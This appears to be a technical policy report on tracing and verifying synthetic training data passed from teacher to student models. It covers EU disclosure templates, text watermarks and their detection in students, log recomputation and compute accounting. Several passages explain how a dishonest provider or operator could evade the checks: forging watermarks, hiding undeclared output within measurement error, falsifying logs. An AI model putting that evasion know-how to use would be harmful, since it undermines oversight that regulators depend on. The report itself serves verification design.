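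Two other standards describe datasets directly. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, published a common set of fields in 2024 for a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes machine learning datasets so that software can load them, and it can include a hash of each file. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets, produces Croissant descriptions automatically, so Croissant is probably the most common of these formats for text corpora. Neither standard requires anyone to sign a count of the tokens each teacher model generated.

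Voluntary documentation has a poor record. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of Hugging Face that found only 44.2% of models had a model card, the basic description of a model.

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), European law has required companies since 2 August 2026 to include provenance signals, such as watermarks or metadata, in AI-generated content. 高 reports that the duty covers text and that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The mark must let software recognise the content as AI-generated, but it doesn't have to identify the model, the customer or the size of the job.

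### The European template for training data

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission designed the form mainly for copyright holders and for people whose personal data developers may have used. The document mentions distillation chiefly as a competition issue, because companies may want to know whether a rival trained on their model.

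Section 2.5 of the form requires developers to say whether they created synthetic data, or had others create it, to train directly on another model's outputs. If that other model is on the market, they must name it. For other models, including their own unreleased ones, they give more general information, which may include a description of what the model was trained on. Without this disclosure, a developer could train a private model on material it preferred not to disclose, train its public model on the private one's outputs, and leave the original material out of the summary.

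The form has no separate figure for synthetic data. Developers report the total size of their text in one of three ranges: below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or above 10 trillion. The middle range would include both the tutoring company's 10 billion tokens and the 1.9 trillion that Nvidia's model generated by rewriting web pages. Developers measure the size after cleaning the data, so the company's 30 billion discarded tokens would not count.

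How much a reader learns about the teacher depends on how the developer obtained the data.

| Source of the generated text | Section of the form | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the developer, or by others on its behalf | 2.5 | The teacher's name if it is on the market, otherwise information about it |
| Bought ready-made from a vendor | 2.2.2 | The dataset's name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
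| Downloaded free from a public site | 2.1 | The dataset's name if it is "large", otherwise a general description |
| Existing data that a model cleaned or enriched | Exempt from 2.5 | Nothing about the model |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type that the developer used. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the limit is 300 billion tokens. That developer could download a synthetic dataset 30 times the size of the tutoring company's without naming it. A developer might also claim that rewriting web pages falls under the exemption for enriched data, though the Commission's examples are depth maps and descriptions of images.

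The Commission presents these limits as a compromise to protect trade secrets. It requires more detail about data that is already public than about private sources, and it does not ask for the exact mix. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a commentary by the European think tank Open Future, criticises the form for accepting broad ranges. That criticism matters more for a verifier trying to account for a particular 40 billion tokens than for copyright holders, who mostly need to know which works a developer used.

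The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used particular content. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission wants developers to update the summary every six months if further training uses data that changes it.

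The tutoring company would publish nothing, because its student model stays below the rules' 10^23 FLOP threshold even if the teacher model's computing counts. The form therefore does not cover small student models trained on a strong teacher's output.

### What developers have published

Developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, and in March Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 by 7 August, five days after the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. By early December, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that probably needed one.

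OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before enforcement began. OpenAI names GPT-5, its o-series models and the GPT-4 family as sources of synthetic data. It says it also uses "specialized internal and third-party models" for subjects and languages where data is scarce, but doesn't name them. A reader can't tell whether any of the third-party models belongs to a competitor, or even roughly how much of the training data is synthetic text.

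In *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax named only its own models, "including MiniMax-M2.7", as sources of synthetic data. MiniMax reports no audio in the model's overall training data but ticks audio as a type of synthetic data it used. Several passages match OpenAI's text word for word, although MiniMax's document is dated eight days earlier, so both may come from an older summary. Standard wording like this is weak evidence about how either company trained a particular model.

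Another Chinese developer, DeepSeek (2026), describes its later training data in the model card for V4 as question-and-answer pairs that its researchers made "manually or automatically". The card doesn't mention other companies' models.

Developers can report more detail than a range. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reported 17 trillion tokens for its open model Apertus v1.5. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists Mistral Small 3.1 as the earlier model on which Ministral 3 8B depends. The form has a field for this because European law treats a modified model as derived from the original. A student model trained on a teacher's outputs has no such entry, however much ability it gained from the teacher.

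The AI Accountability Lab's grades suggest that the form is part of the problem. In *Minimax M3* (2026), the lab gave the company's whole document 70% for transparency but its section on synthetic and other data 93%. A developer can therefore get a near-perfect score on that section without revealing how much text its teacher models generated. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab criticized developers for describing synthetic data vaguely even where the form has explicit fields for it.

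The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that one group of requests was aimed especially at companies that had not published summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office.

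No fine over a summary has become public. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a first test over safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in late November that the Commission was still questioning both companies about the incidents. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer in confidence, so it could ask for synthetic token counts without changing the public form.

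### Proposals for confidential reporting

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes that developers report to a government auditor instead of the public. Developers above a threshold, initially based on training cost, would disclose the datasets they used for pre-training and later training. They would use a secure platform to report each dataset's size, sources and composition, how they filtered it, and any significant changes in their data practices. The auditor could receive the exact mix of data that the European form leaves out, as long as companies trusted the government to protect it.

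Hausenloy and colleagues would also extend customer checks to data vendors. A vendor would verify the identity of anyone buying a large amount of data, or especially sensitive data, and keep a record of the sale. Regulators would set the transaction thresholds. If this duty also applied to companies that sell a model's output, the tutoring company's provider would be a data vendor and would have to report its sale of 40 billion tokens. They don't propose this, and their examples of vendors are firms such as Scale AI, which supplies training data, and Getty Images.

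One proposal sets rules that follow training data as it passes from producers through vendors to developers. A developer that generates its own training data skips those steps, and the proposal acknowledges that synthetic data threatens the whole approach because developers can generate and use it covertly. It also notes that dangerous synthetic data could come from models outside the regulated system, which makes international coordination necessary.

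In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy (2025) call the supply chain "degenerate" when the same people generate the data, process it and train on it. They propose three ways to improve models with synthetic data: training them to resist attacks, filling gaps in real datasets and reinforcing chosen values. None would help a regulator find out that a generation job had taken place. The 2024 reporting proposal is more useful for that purpose, though it would still depend on developers' honesty about data that never left their own computers.

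### Comparing the two declarations

A verifier with declarations from both the provider and the customer could check one against the other. For example, the provider might report that it generated 40 billion tokens with teacher T for Customer C. When the customer trains, it would report using 10 billion tokens from teacher T under the same job number and account for the 30 billion it discarded. The European summaries could not be used for this check because they do not include job numbers, generation dates or token counts for each teacher.

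Even with better forms, the two reports would often differ, as trading partners' declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention do. The table lists some possible reasons.

| What the verifier sees | Possible innocent reason | Possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| A declared job that no developer lists | The customer published the text, used it for testing or has not trained yet | A secret training run |
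| A developer lists a teacher, but no provider declared the job | Each purchase was below the threshold, or the developer ran an open-weight model itself | A provider hid the job |
| The developer reports fewer tokens than the provider | Filtering | Part of the dataset went to another developer |
| The developer reports more tokens than the provider | Translation, a different tokenizer or repeated training on the same text | Text from an undeclared job |

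As a hypothetical example, suppose providers declare 1,000 jobs in a year and the customers of five of them secretly train on the output. If 40% of the honest jobs also fail to match, the verifier has 403 cases to investigate, and only one in 81 is a violation. The verifier could reduce the number of innocent cases by asking every customer, including those that never trained a model, to file a short statement when they finish with a dataset. If this cut the innocent cases to 3% of honest jobs, the verifier would have 35 cases, and one in seven would be a violation. A small staff could investigate 35 cases, although a dishonest customer could still file a false statement.

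Signs of a teacher model's influence in a student model would not show whether the developer had bought millions of the teacher's answers or collected them by accident. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training. The quantity of generated text might help a verifier distinguish deliberate from accidental collection, since a developer is unlikely to pick up 10 billion tokens of algebra written by one model from the open web, but the verifier would need access to the training data to measure it.

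Comparing the two declarations is least useful when the same company runs the teacher model and trains the student, as OpenAI and MiniMax did for most or all of the teachers they name. That company can make them agree, whether or not either is true. The verifier would need evidence from outside the company's paperwork, such as the chip-hours recorded at the data centre.

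## Watermarks in generated text

A provider can also watermark the words themselves in a way readers can't notice. Unlike a signed manifest, a watermark stays with the text when somebody copies an answer into another file, so an inspector could look for it in a developer's training data and perhaps in the student model's answers.

### How a key leaves a pattern

Language model software draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a simple way to bias this draw. The software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose a "green list", a random-looking part of the vocabulary that changes from one position to the next, and makes the tokens on it slightly more likely. A detector with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens without running the model.

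Ordinary text contains green tokens too, by chance. If each list covers a fraction γ of the vocabulary, and a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the test statistic is:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of random variation. The 2023 paper's example passage has 28 green tokens, compared with about 9 expected if a person had written it. If the green lists cover a quarter of the vocabulary, the passage is 36 tokens long and z is 7.3.

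A weaker tilt takes more text to detect. The table assumes green lists that cover a quarter of the vocabulary and a tilt that raises the share of green tokens to 35%.

| Tokens | Green by chance | Green in marked text | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 35 | 2.3 | About 1 in 60 |
| 400 | 100 | 140 | 4.6 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 560 | 9.2 | Less than 1 in 10^18 |

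Quadrupling the length of a text doubles z, because the surplus grows in proportion to the length while random variation grows only with the square root of the length. Testing many short texts is still a problem. A verifier who tested the tutoring company's 2 million remaining answers one by one, with a cut-off of 1 in 200,000, would get about ten false alarms even if none of the answers were watermarked.

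Raising the green tokens' probabilities changes what the model writes, so companies prefer watermarks that leave the probabilities alone and replace the random numbers used to choose each token. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang et al., 2026) describes a watermark of this kind from Meta. For every candidate token, the key and the three preceding tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1. The software raises R to the power 1/p, where p is the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest result.

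Suppose the model gives "so" a probability of 60% and "thus" 40%, and the key assigns them random numbers R of 0.5 and 0.7. The software raises each R to the power 1/p, where p is the word's probability. This gives 0.31 for "so" and 0.41 for "thus", so it picks "thus". Different preceding words would give different values of R, and overall "so" would still be picked 60% of the time. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text. Each token of unmarked text contributes 1 on average, while marked text contributes more because the chosen tokens tend to have high values of R. Here "thus" contributes 1.2.

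Neither design can mark a token that has no alternative. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", where only "4" will do, and says that code generally carries less of the mark than other text. Long mathematical reasoning still leaves plenty of choices. In the TextSeal tests, a typical maths solution marked with SynthID-Text, an earlier watermark from Google DeepMind, scored so high that unmarked text would score as high only about once in 10^14 cases. An inspector with the tutoring company's files and the right key should therefore find the teacher's mark easily, provided the company hasn't rewritten the text.

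### SynthID-Text and its successors

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, was the first text watermark in a large public service. It runs a tournament among candidate tokens drawn from the model's probabilities. In each round, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1, and the higher number wins. The detector averages these numbers over the tokens in a text, and the average should be close to one half in unmarked text and higher in watermarked text. Google DeepMind tested the method on part of the traffic to its Gemini model and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

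Google has since built the system into Gemini's production software and released its code (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now carry the mark, including several released before August 2026. The mark also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable under some settings.

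OpenAI plans to watermark text but has been slower to do so. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, the company reportedly built a text watermark but held it back because people might get around it, and as of August 2026 it had not said when marking would begin. A verifier therefore could not yet assume that every strong teacher model marks its output.

### Finding the mark in the student

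An inspector may have the student model but not its training data. Researchers call a watermark "radioactive" if it leaves a detectable trace in models trained on the marked text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, using a version of Meta's Llama 2 as the teacher. The teacher generated 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. The team then trained copies of the older Llama 1 on mixtures in which 0 to 100% of the text carried a green-list watermark.

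Their most sensitive test requires access to the student's parameters. The tester feeds watermarked text into the student and checks whether it predicts green tokens more often than expected by chance. If the tester can only query the student, the test scores the student's new answers instead, and it scored 600,000 tokens of them, equivalent to about 10,000 queries. Both tests work much better if the tester has the text that the teacher originally generated for the student's developer.

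The table gives results from this experiment and two newer ones. The last column gives the probability that a model with no marked training data would score as high.

| Experiment | Marked share of training data | Access to the student | Teacher's text that the tester held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 2024 | 1% | Parameters | The original text | Chance below 10^-30 |
| Instructions, 2024 | 5% | Parameters | Other marked text | Chance below 10^-5 |
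| Instructions, 2024 | 1% | Answers only | The original text | Chance below 10^-10 |
| Instructions, 2024 | 10% | Answers only | Other marked text | Chance about 10^-5 |
| Maths, May 2026 | 100% | Parameters | The original text | Chance about 10^-110 |
| Maths, October 2026 | 100% | Answers only | Other marked text, made for the test | 45 to 79% of students caught, with 0.1% false alarms |

These results strongly support keeping the text of declared jobs beyond the usual 30 days. In 2024, a tester who had the original text could detect training on it when only 1% of the training data was marked, even if the tester could only ask the student questions. The tester doesn't need to know which answers the student's developer kept. With the student's parameters, the 2024 test still gave a false-positive chance below 10^-30 when only a tenth of the stored text had been used in training, which is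 less than the quarter the tutoring company keeps.

The test also has to count each combination of a token and its preceding words only once, because otherwise a phrase that recurs thousands of times counts as thousands of pieces of evidence. The questions in the answers-only test contain marked text themselves, and a student may simply copy green tokens from them. The test must therefore also skip any token if the few words just before it already appear together in the question. When Sander and colleagues counted those tokens in 2024, the answers-only test gave p-values below 10^-30 for models that had never seen marked text, so a verifier who counted them would wrongly accuse a developer with apparent certainty.

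In the May 2026 experiment, Sander and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a larger model's watermarked solutions to maths problems. The smaller model's score on school maths rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, and the watermarks of all three systems they tried, including SynthID-Text, were detectable in it. The detection test used the smaller model's parameters and the solutions, and a rival state is unlikely to provide both.

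Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, also at Meta, tried to do without both in *Watermark Basins* (2026). They put 1,900 maths questions to each suspect and calculated how a small reference model would have to change to write similar answers. After removing the changes that unmarked models also produce, they compared the rest with the effect of the teacher's text under its true key and under 999 decoy keys. The true key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching best by coincidence. They tested 24 types of student and caught 79% when the mark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method caught 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

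Their test has two limits that matter for an agreement. It did no better than guessing when 10% or less of the training data carried the mark. The 500 billion tokens of reasoning data in GLM-4.5 were about 2% of that model's training data. The tester also has to ask about the right subject. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test caught 83% of students with questions like those in their training data, but 4% with questions about code and 1% with general chat. The purpose field on a declaration would help, because the verifier could see from it that the tutoring company had bought text about algebra.

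A student model can write its own answers and learn from a teacher model's scores alone, which would hardly register in a count of generated tokens. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put a mark in the scores. Their teacher slightly favoured one of two equally good approaches, such as one programming style over another, and the students picked up the preference. Their test detected all eight marked students from their answers and flagged none of 40 unmarked models. The sample of marked students is small, but nobody had covered this channel before.

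*Asking Back* (2026) likewise reports that behavioural habits passed from one teacher model to three families of student models. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead plant invented facts in the training data and later question the model about them. This method may suit a copyright holder, but a provider would struggle to sell datasets to which it had deliberately added false statements.

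All the experiments in the table adapted an existing model with a modest amount of text. They don't show how well a mark survives when a developer trains a large model from scratch on trillions of tokens.

### Editing, translation and mixing

The score of each token depends on the tokens before it, so a single edit affects several scores. With a window of three preceding tokens, changing one token in ten at random leaves about 66% of the scores intact (0.9^4), and the detector needs a little over twice as much text to reach the same z-score. Changing half the tokens leaves only about 6% intact. This is consistent with Anthropic's description of Claude's mark, which probably survives light editing but not a complete rewrite.

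Translation replaces every token, and Anthropic says that the mark may disappear when somebody translates or heavily paraphrases the text. It also says that a translation by Claude carries Claude's mark whoever wrote the original. If the tutoring company had another model translate its dataset, an inspector might find the translator's mark but not the teacher's. A watermark is therefore a poor substitute for an honest record of rewriting. Human writing can also be marked as AI text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could end up with an AI mark on its own draft after using Claude to tidy it.

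Traces of a watermark in a student model can also be harder to detect in some languages than in others. In 2024, Sander and colleagues trained a student model on watermarked English text and tested its answers in several languages. The probability of seeing such traces by chance was below 10^-50 in English but nearly 1 in 100 in the language with the weakest result.

Mixing marked text with other text dilutes the signal. TextSeal placed 400 marked tokens in longer documents, and a test of the whole document stopped being significant beyond about 4,000 tokens. A search for marked passages still found them in documents of 12,000 tokens, but it was less reliable when the 400 tokens were split into five pieces. Dilution matters less for training data made up of complete answers, because an inspector can test each answer separately.

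Changes to the student after distillation also affect detection. Chang and colleagues found that light compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, barely reduced it. After further training on unmarked reasoning text, their test that used only the student's answers did no better than chance, but a test that used its parameters still caught 82% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Access to parameters is therefore worth negotiating for, though it is the more sensitive request.

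### Marks on the wrong model's text

A student model trained on a teacher's watermarked text can learn to reproduce the watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a detector can attribute the student's text to the teacher, and warned that somebody could use this to damage a developer's reputation. The ability faded after further training on unwatermarked text, and subtler watermarks took many more examples to learn. *DITTO* (2025) describes a more general way to imitate a chosen model's watermark after training on its output.

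Under an agreement, a forged watermark could make it look as though an American provider had secretly supplied a Chinese developer, or the reverse. The same error could happen by accident if a student model that still reproduces its teacher's watermark generates data for a third model. The verifier can check the provider's committed log, because text that the teacher wrote should match an entry. If no entry matches, the verifier still has to work out whether somebody forged or rewrote the text, or the provider left the job out of its log.

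### Duties to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones. Cobalt, another law firm, notes that amendments effective 27 July postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the August date.

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can comply. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, providers must mark output, and those who use AI systems must disclose deepfakes and certain texts. Information Age says very short text is exempt. The Commission says its AI Office will review the code at least every two years because marking and detection methods are changing quickly.

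China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Services open to the public must add a visible notice to generated content and a hidden label to the file's metadata giving the provider's name or code and a content number. The Measures encourage but don't require watermarks within the content, and they forbid forging or maliciously removing labels. A provider may supply content without the visible notice to a user who accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a record of that user for at least six months. A company buying training data would probably want text without the notice, so these records might include many of the buyers that a verifier cares about.

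### Could these marks trace datasets?

The European duty is meant to inform readers, who only need to know that a machine wrote something. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, quotes the code's aims, which include a better internal market and "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. A verifier also needs to know which model wrote a dataset, in which job and for whom. Claude's mark shows only how likely it is that Claude was involved. Anthropic says that neither the mark nor its key contains anything about the customer, so the tutoring company's 40 billion tokens would carry the same mark as emails Claude wrote for a million people.

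A provider could close this gap by using a separate key for every declared job. The detector would then have to try each key, and every extra attempt adds another chance of a false match. With 1,000 keys, the cut-off would need to be 1,000 times stricter to compensate. Tightening it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million takes about 1.7 times as much text, which is trivial for a dataset. The drawbacks are having to manage the keys and having to tell customers that their text now identifies their order.

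Both sets of legal rules concern services on the market or open to the public, so they probably don't cover text that a company generates with an unreleased model for its own training. An operator running an open-weight model can also switch marking off. An agreement would need its own marking rule for monitored data centres, whoever the output is for.

### Open detectors and secret keys

Publishing the detection method does little harm, and Google and Meta have released their code. Publishing the watermark key is riskier. Every state could then test any text without asking permission, but anyone could also write text that passes as the provider's, and a dishonest developer could check in advance whether its edited dataset still triggered the detector.

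If the provider keeps the key secret, it has to run the test itself. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, journalists and independent researchers. Relying on the provider is a drawback for a verifier in another state. A Chinese inspector, for example, would have to send a Chinese company's training data to an American provider and trust the result.

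A sealed machine that both sides have inspected would be a better compromise. The provider would load the key, the inspector would load the text, and the machine would output only a score. Detection is fast enough for this. At the speed the TextSeal team measured for its simplest test, one chip would take about 19 hours to check all 10 billion tokens of the tutoring company's dataset, and seven seconds to check a sample of a million. Using a separate key for each job would reduce the danger further, because a leaked key would let somebody forge only that job's text.

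The provider should also submit a fingerprint of each key before it starts generating text. Otherwise, it could later try a million keys on text from an innocent competitor's model and present the one that scored best, whose score would seem to have only a one-in-a-million probability of arising by chance.

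## Checking that declarations are true and complete

A verifier who receives the provider's form for the tutoring company's job needs to know whether the form is true and whether the provider has left out other jobs. These questions need different evidence. If the provider declares the 40 billion tokens but names a weaker teacher than the one it used, a verifier can find the error by examining the record. But if the provider never declares the job, the verifier has no record to examine.

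Baker and colleagues divide verification similarly, then split each half again. A verifier has to establish that declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no data centres are missing from the list. A cheat will target the weakest of these checks, so the scheme is roughly as strong as that check.

### Rerunning a random sample

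Recomputation tests whether a record is true. The verifier picks an entry from the log at random, and the provider supplies the original prompt, answer, random seed and settings. A machine in a sealed room runs the declared model on that prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer. The provider has already submitted a commitment to its log, so it can't change an entry after the verifier picks it.

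Suppose a fraction f of the records is false. One random pick is true with probability 1 − f, and n picks are all true with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 300 samples have a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of including at least one false record. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 samples work as well for 8 billion records as for the tutoring company's 8 million. The last column of the table gives the share of the company's 40 billion tokens that the verifier would have to rerun.

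| Share of records that are false | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the job rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.0004% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.04% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.4% |

Rerunning 300 answers of 5,000 tokens each would take about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or 25 minutes of one H100's time.

The number of samples a verifier needs depends heavily on which log it samples from. Suppose a provider's whole service writes a billion log entries a day, and the provider has attributed all the tutoring company's answers to a weaker model. Over the seven days of the job, the false entries make up 0.11% of the log, and the verifier needs about 2,600 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. In a full year's log they make up 0.002%, and the verifier needs about 137,000. Sampling every week takes about as many samples over a year, but it exposes the false entries much sooner.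 Sampling each declared job separately takes far fewer. If the provider declared the tutoring company's job under the weaker model's name, every entry in that job would be false, and a single sample from it could expose the false declaration.

Recomputation tests only the fields that depend on the model. A perfect match supports the claim that teacher T wrote an answer, but it doesn't show who ordered the answer or how many copies exist.

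### Why an honest rerun can differ

Running the same request twice doesn't always produce the same text. Chips round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and so does adding another 0.004. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

A large model performs billions of additions for every token, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip is processing together, which varies with traffic. Changing the order changes the results slightly. This can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times,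 always taking its most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

A verifier who insisted on identical text would therefore accuse honest providers. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by checking one token at a time. The verifier feeds the recorded answer into the model and uses the same random seed to work out which token the model would have picked at each position. An early difference then affects the score at only one position. Processing a finished answer is also often three to five times as fast as writing it.

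In tests on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the others, the researchers measured how far the recorded token trailed the verifier's choice and averaged the scores over many tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 300 tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, that a provider had swapped a model for a version compressed to a quarter of its size. Subtler changes to the number format took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

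The method worked less well when the provider and verifier used different hardware. With a mixture of A100 and H200 chips, it couldn't reliably detect a small increase in the largest model's randomness setting, which it could detect within a few thousand tokens when both sides used the same chips and software. Substituting a different teacher should be easier to detect than any of these changes, because two different models disagree about far more tokens than two copies of the same model.

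The token check requires the provider to keep nothing extra except the seeds. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a more sensitive method, in which the provider saves compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. This method recognised the compressed model from two tokens, but in the hardest case it needed 7.25 bytes per token to work well. For the tutoring company's job, that would be 290 gigabytes, nearly twice the size of the text. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes an earlier fingerprint of this kind, which takes up less than a thousandth of the storage that the calculations themselves would need.

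Internal fingerprints can show that a text and a set of calculations belong together, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that the text could still have come from somewhere else. This is a serious weakness for tracing datasets, because a declaration has to establish which model wrote the text. The verifier would therefore also need the seeds and the token check.

### Matching every bit

Tolerating small differences also gives a dishonest provider some room to make unreported changes. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that verifiers often don't need this tolerance. In the paper's experiments, ordinary inference software gave bit-identical results as long as the hardware and software details that Cankaya wants providers to log stayed the same. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order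 they arrive.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values from a block of a model with 4 billion parameters. The program covers only Nvidia chips and doesn't yet handle mixtures of experts, the design of most leading models. It would need little hardware at the sample sizes above. Counting only the raw arithmetic, checking 3,200 typical requests a day to a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three server processors, and Cankaya expects imitating the rounding to raise that at least tenfold.

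The provider could also run software that always adds numbers in the same order. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper on such software, reports that the software slowed a model by 1.8%. Two H100 machines gave identical results every time, but an A100 and an H100 never did. A verifier who wants exact matches therefore needs the provider's type of chip or a program like Cankaya's.

Cryptographic proofs would let the verifier check an answer without rerunning the model. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running and proving one request to a 70-billion-parameter model took about 13.9 hours, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. At that speed, proving 300 answers one after another would take almost six months.

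Any of these checks will sometimes flag an honest provider. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a verifier who examines 1,000 honest jobs will get about ten alarms. Retesting with new samples will clear the alarms that arose by chance, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a wrongly recorded software version. In the working draft on network taps, Cankaya proposes that rival states agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, to determine whether a mismatch came from error or cheating. If they treated every software bug as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse.

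### Looking for jobs that nobody declared

A log can omit a whole job even if every record in it passes these tests. To find missing jobs, the verifier can balance a site's chip time against its operator's declarations, much as inspectors balance a chemical plant's stocks. Researchers call this compute accounting. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the verifier first verifies the declared work, then checks whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

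Baker and colleagues propose measuring the chips' activity with sensors such as power meters. A large undeclared job should make the declared work look unnecessarily slow or make the chips use more power than that work needs. The detailed pattern of power use may also differ from what the verifier expects.

An operator can hide some output within the verifier's margin of error. Suppose a site can generate 10^12 tokens a month, and the verifier can measure this to within 5%. The operator could leave out 50 billion tokens, more than the tutoring company's whole dataset, and the gap would look like measurement error. Over ten months, these gaps would total 500 billion tokens, as much as the reasoning data that went into GLM-4.5.

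This hypothetical site is also small, because generating 10^12 tokens a month with the tutoring company's teacher model would take about 390 H100s. A site with 100,000 H100s could generate about 260 trillion tokens a month. Five percent of that is 13 trillion tokens, twice the size of the complete Nemotron-CC training set. To notice a missing job of 5 billion tokens there, the verifier would have to measure the site's output to within 0.002%.

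Even 5% would be hard to achieve. It is the difference between chips running at 40% of their peak speed and at 42%, and speeds in normal training vary between 20% and 60%. Measuring for longer reduces only random errors. Over twelve months, a random monthly error of 5% averages out to about 1.4%, so a steady shortfall of 5% would stand out. But if an operator has persuaded the verifier that its chips are slower than they are, the error is the same every month, and the operator can hide the same shortfall indefinitely.

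Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and think methods that observe chips from outside suit rules under which a small undeclared share does little harm. Better precision may also require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. The network taps in Cankaya's design don't depend on an estimate of capacity, because an undeclared answer would still leave hashes that the operator would have to explain.

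### Telling training from inference

A verifier could shrink the unexplained remainder by finding out what kind of work the chips did. The speed of the network between machines is a useful clue, which is why Scher and Thiergart favour limiting it. When many machines train a model together, they must exchange updates to its parameters at every step, about 1.3 terabytes each time for a model with 671 billion parameters. After training, each group of machines that holds a copy of the model can answer prompts without communicating with the other groups.

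Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two machines, each with two A100 chips, in a project that MIRI's governance team supervised. Training sent 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text prompts sent about 10 kilobytes a second and generating images peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabyte a second, with an exception for loading a model, which briefly needs more.

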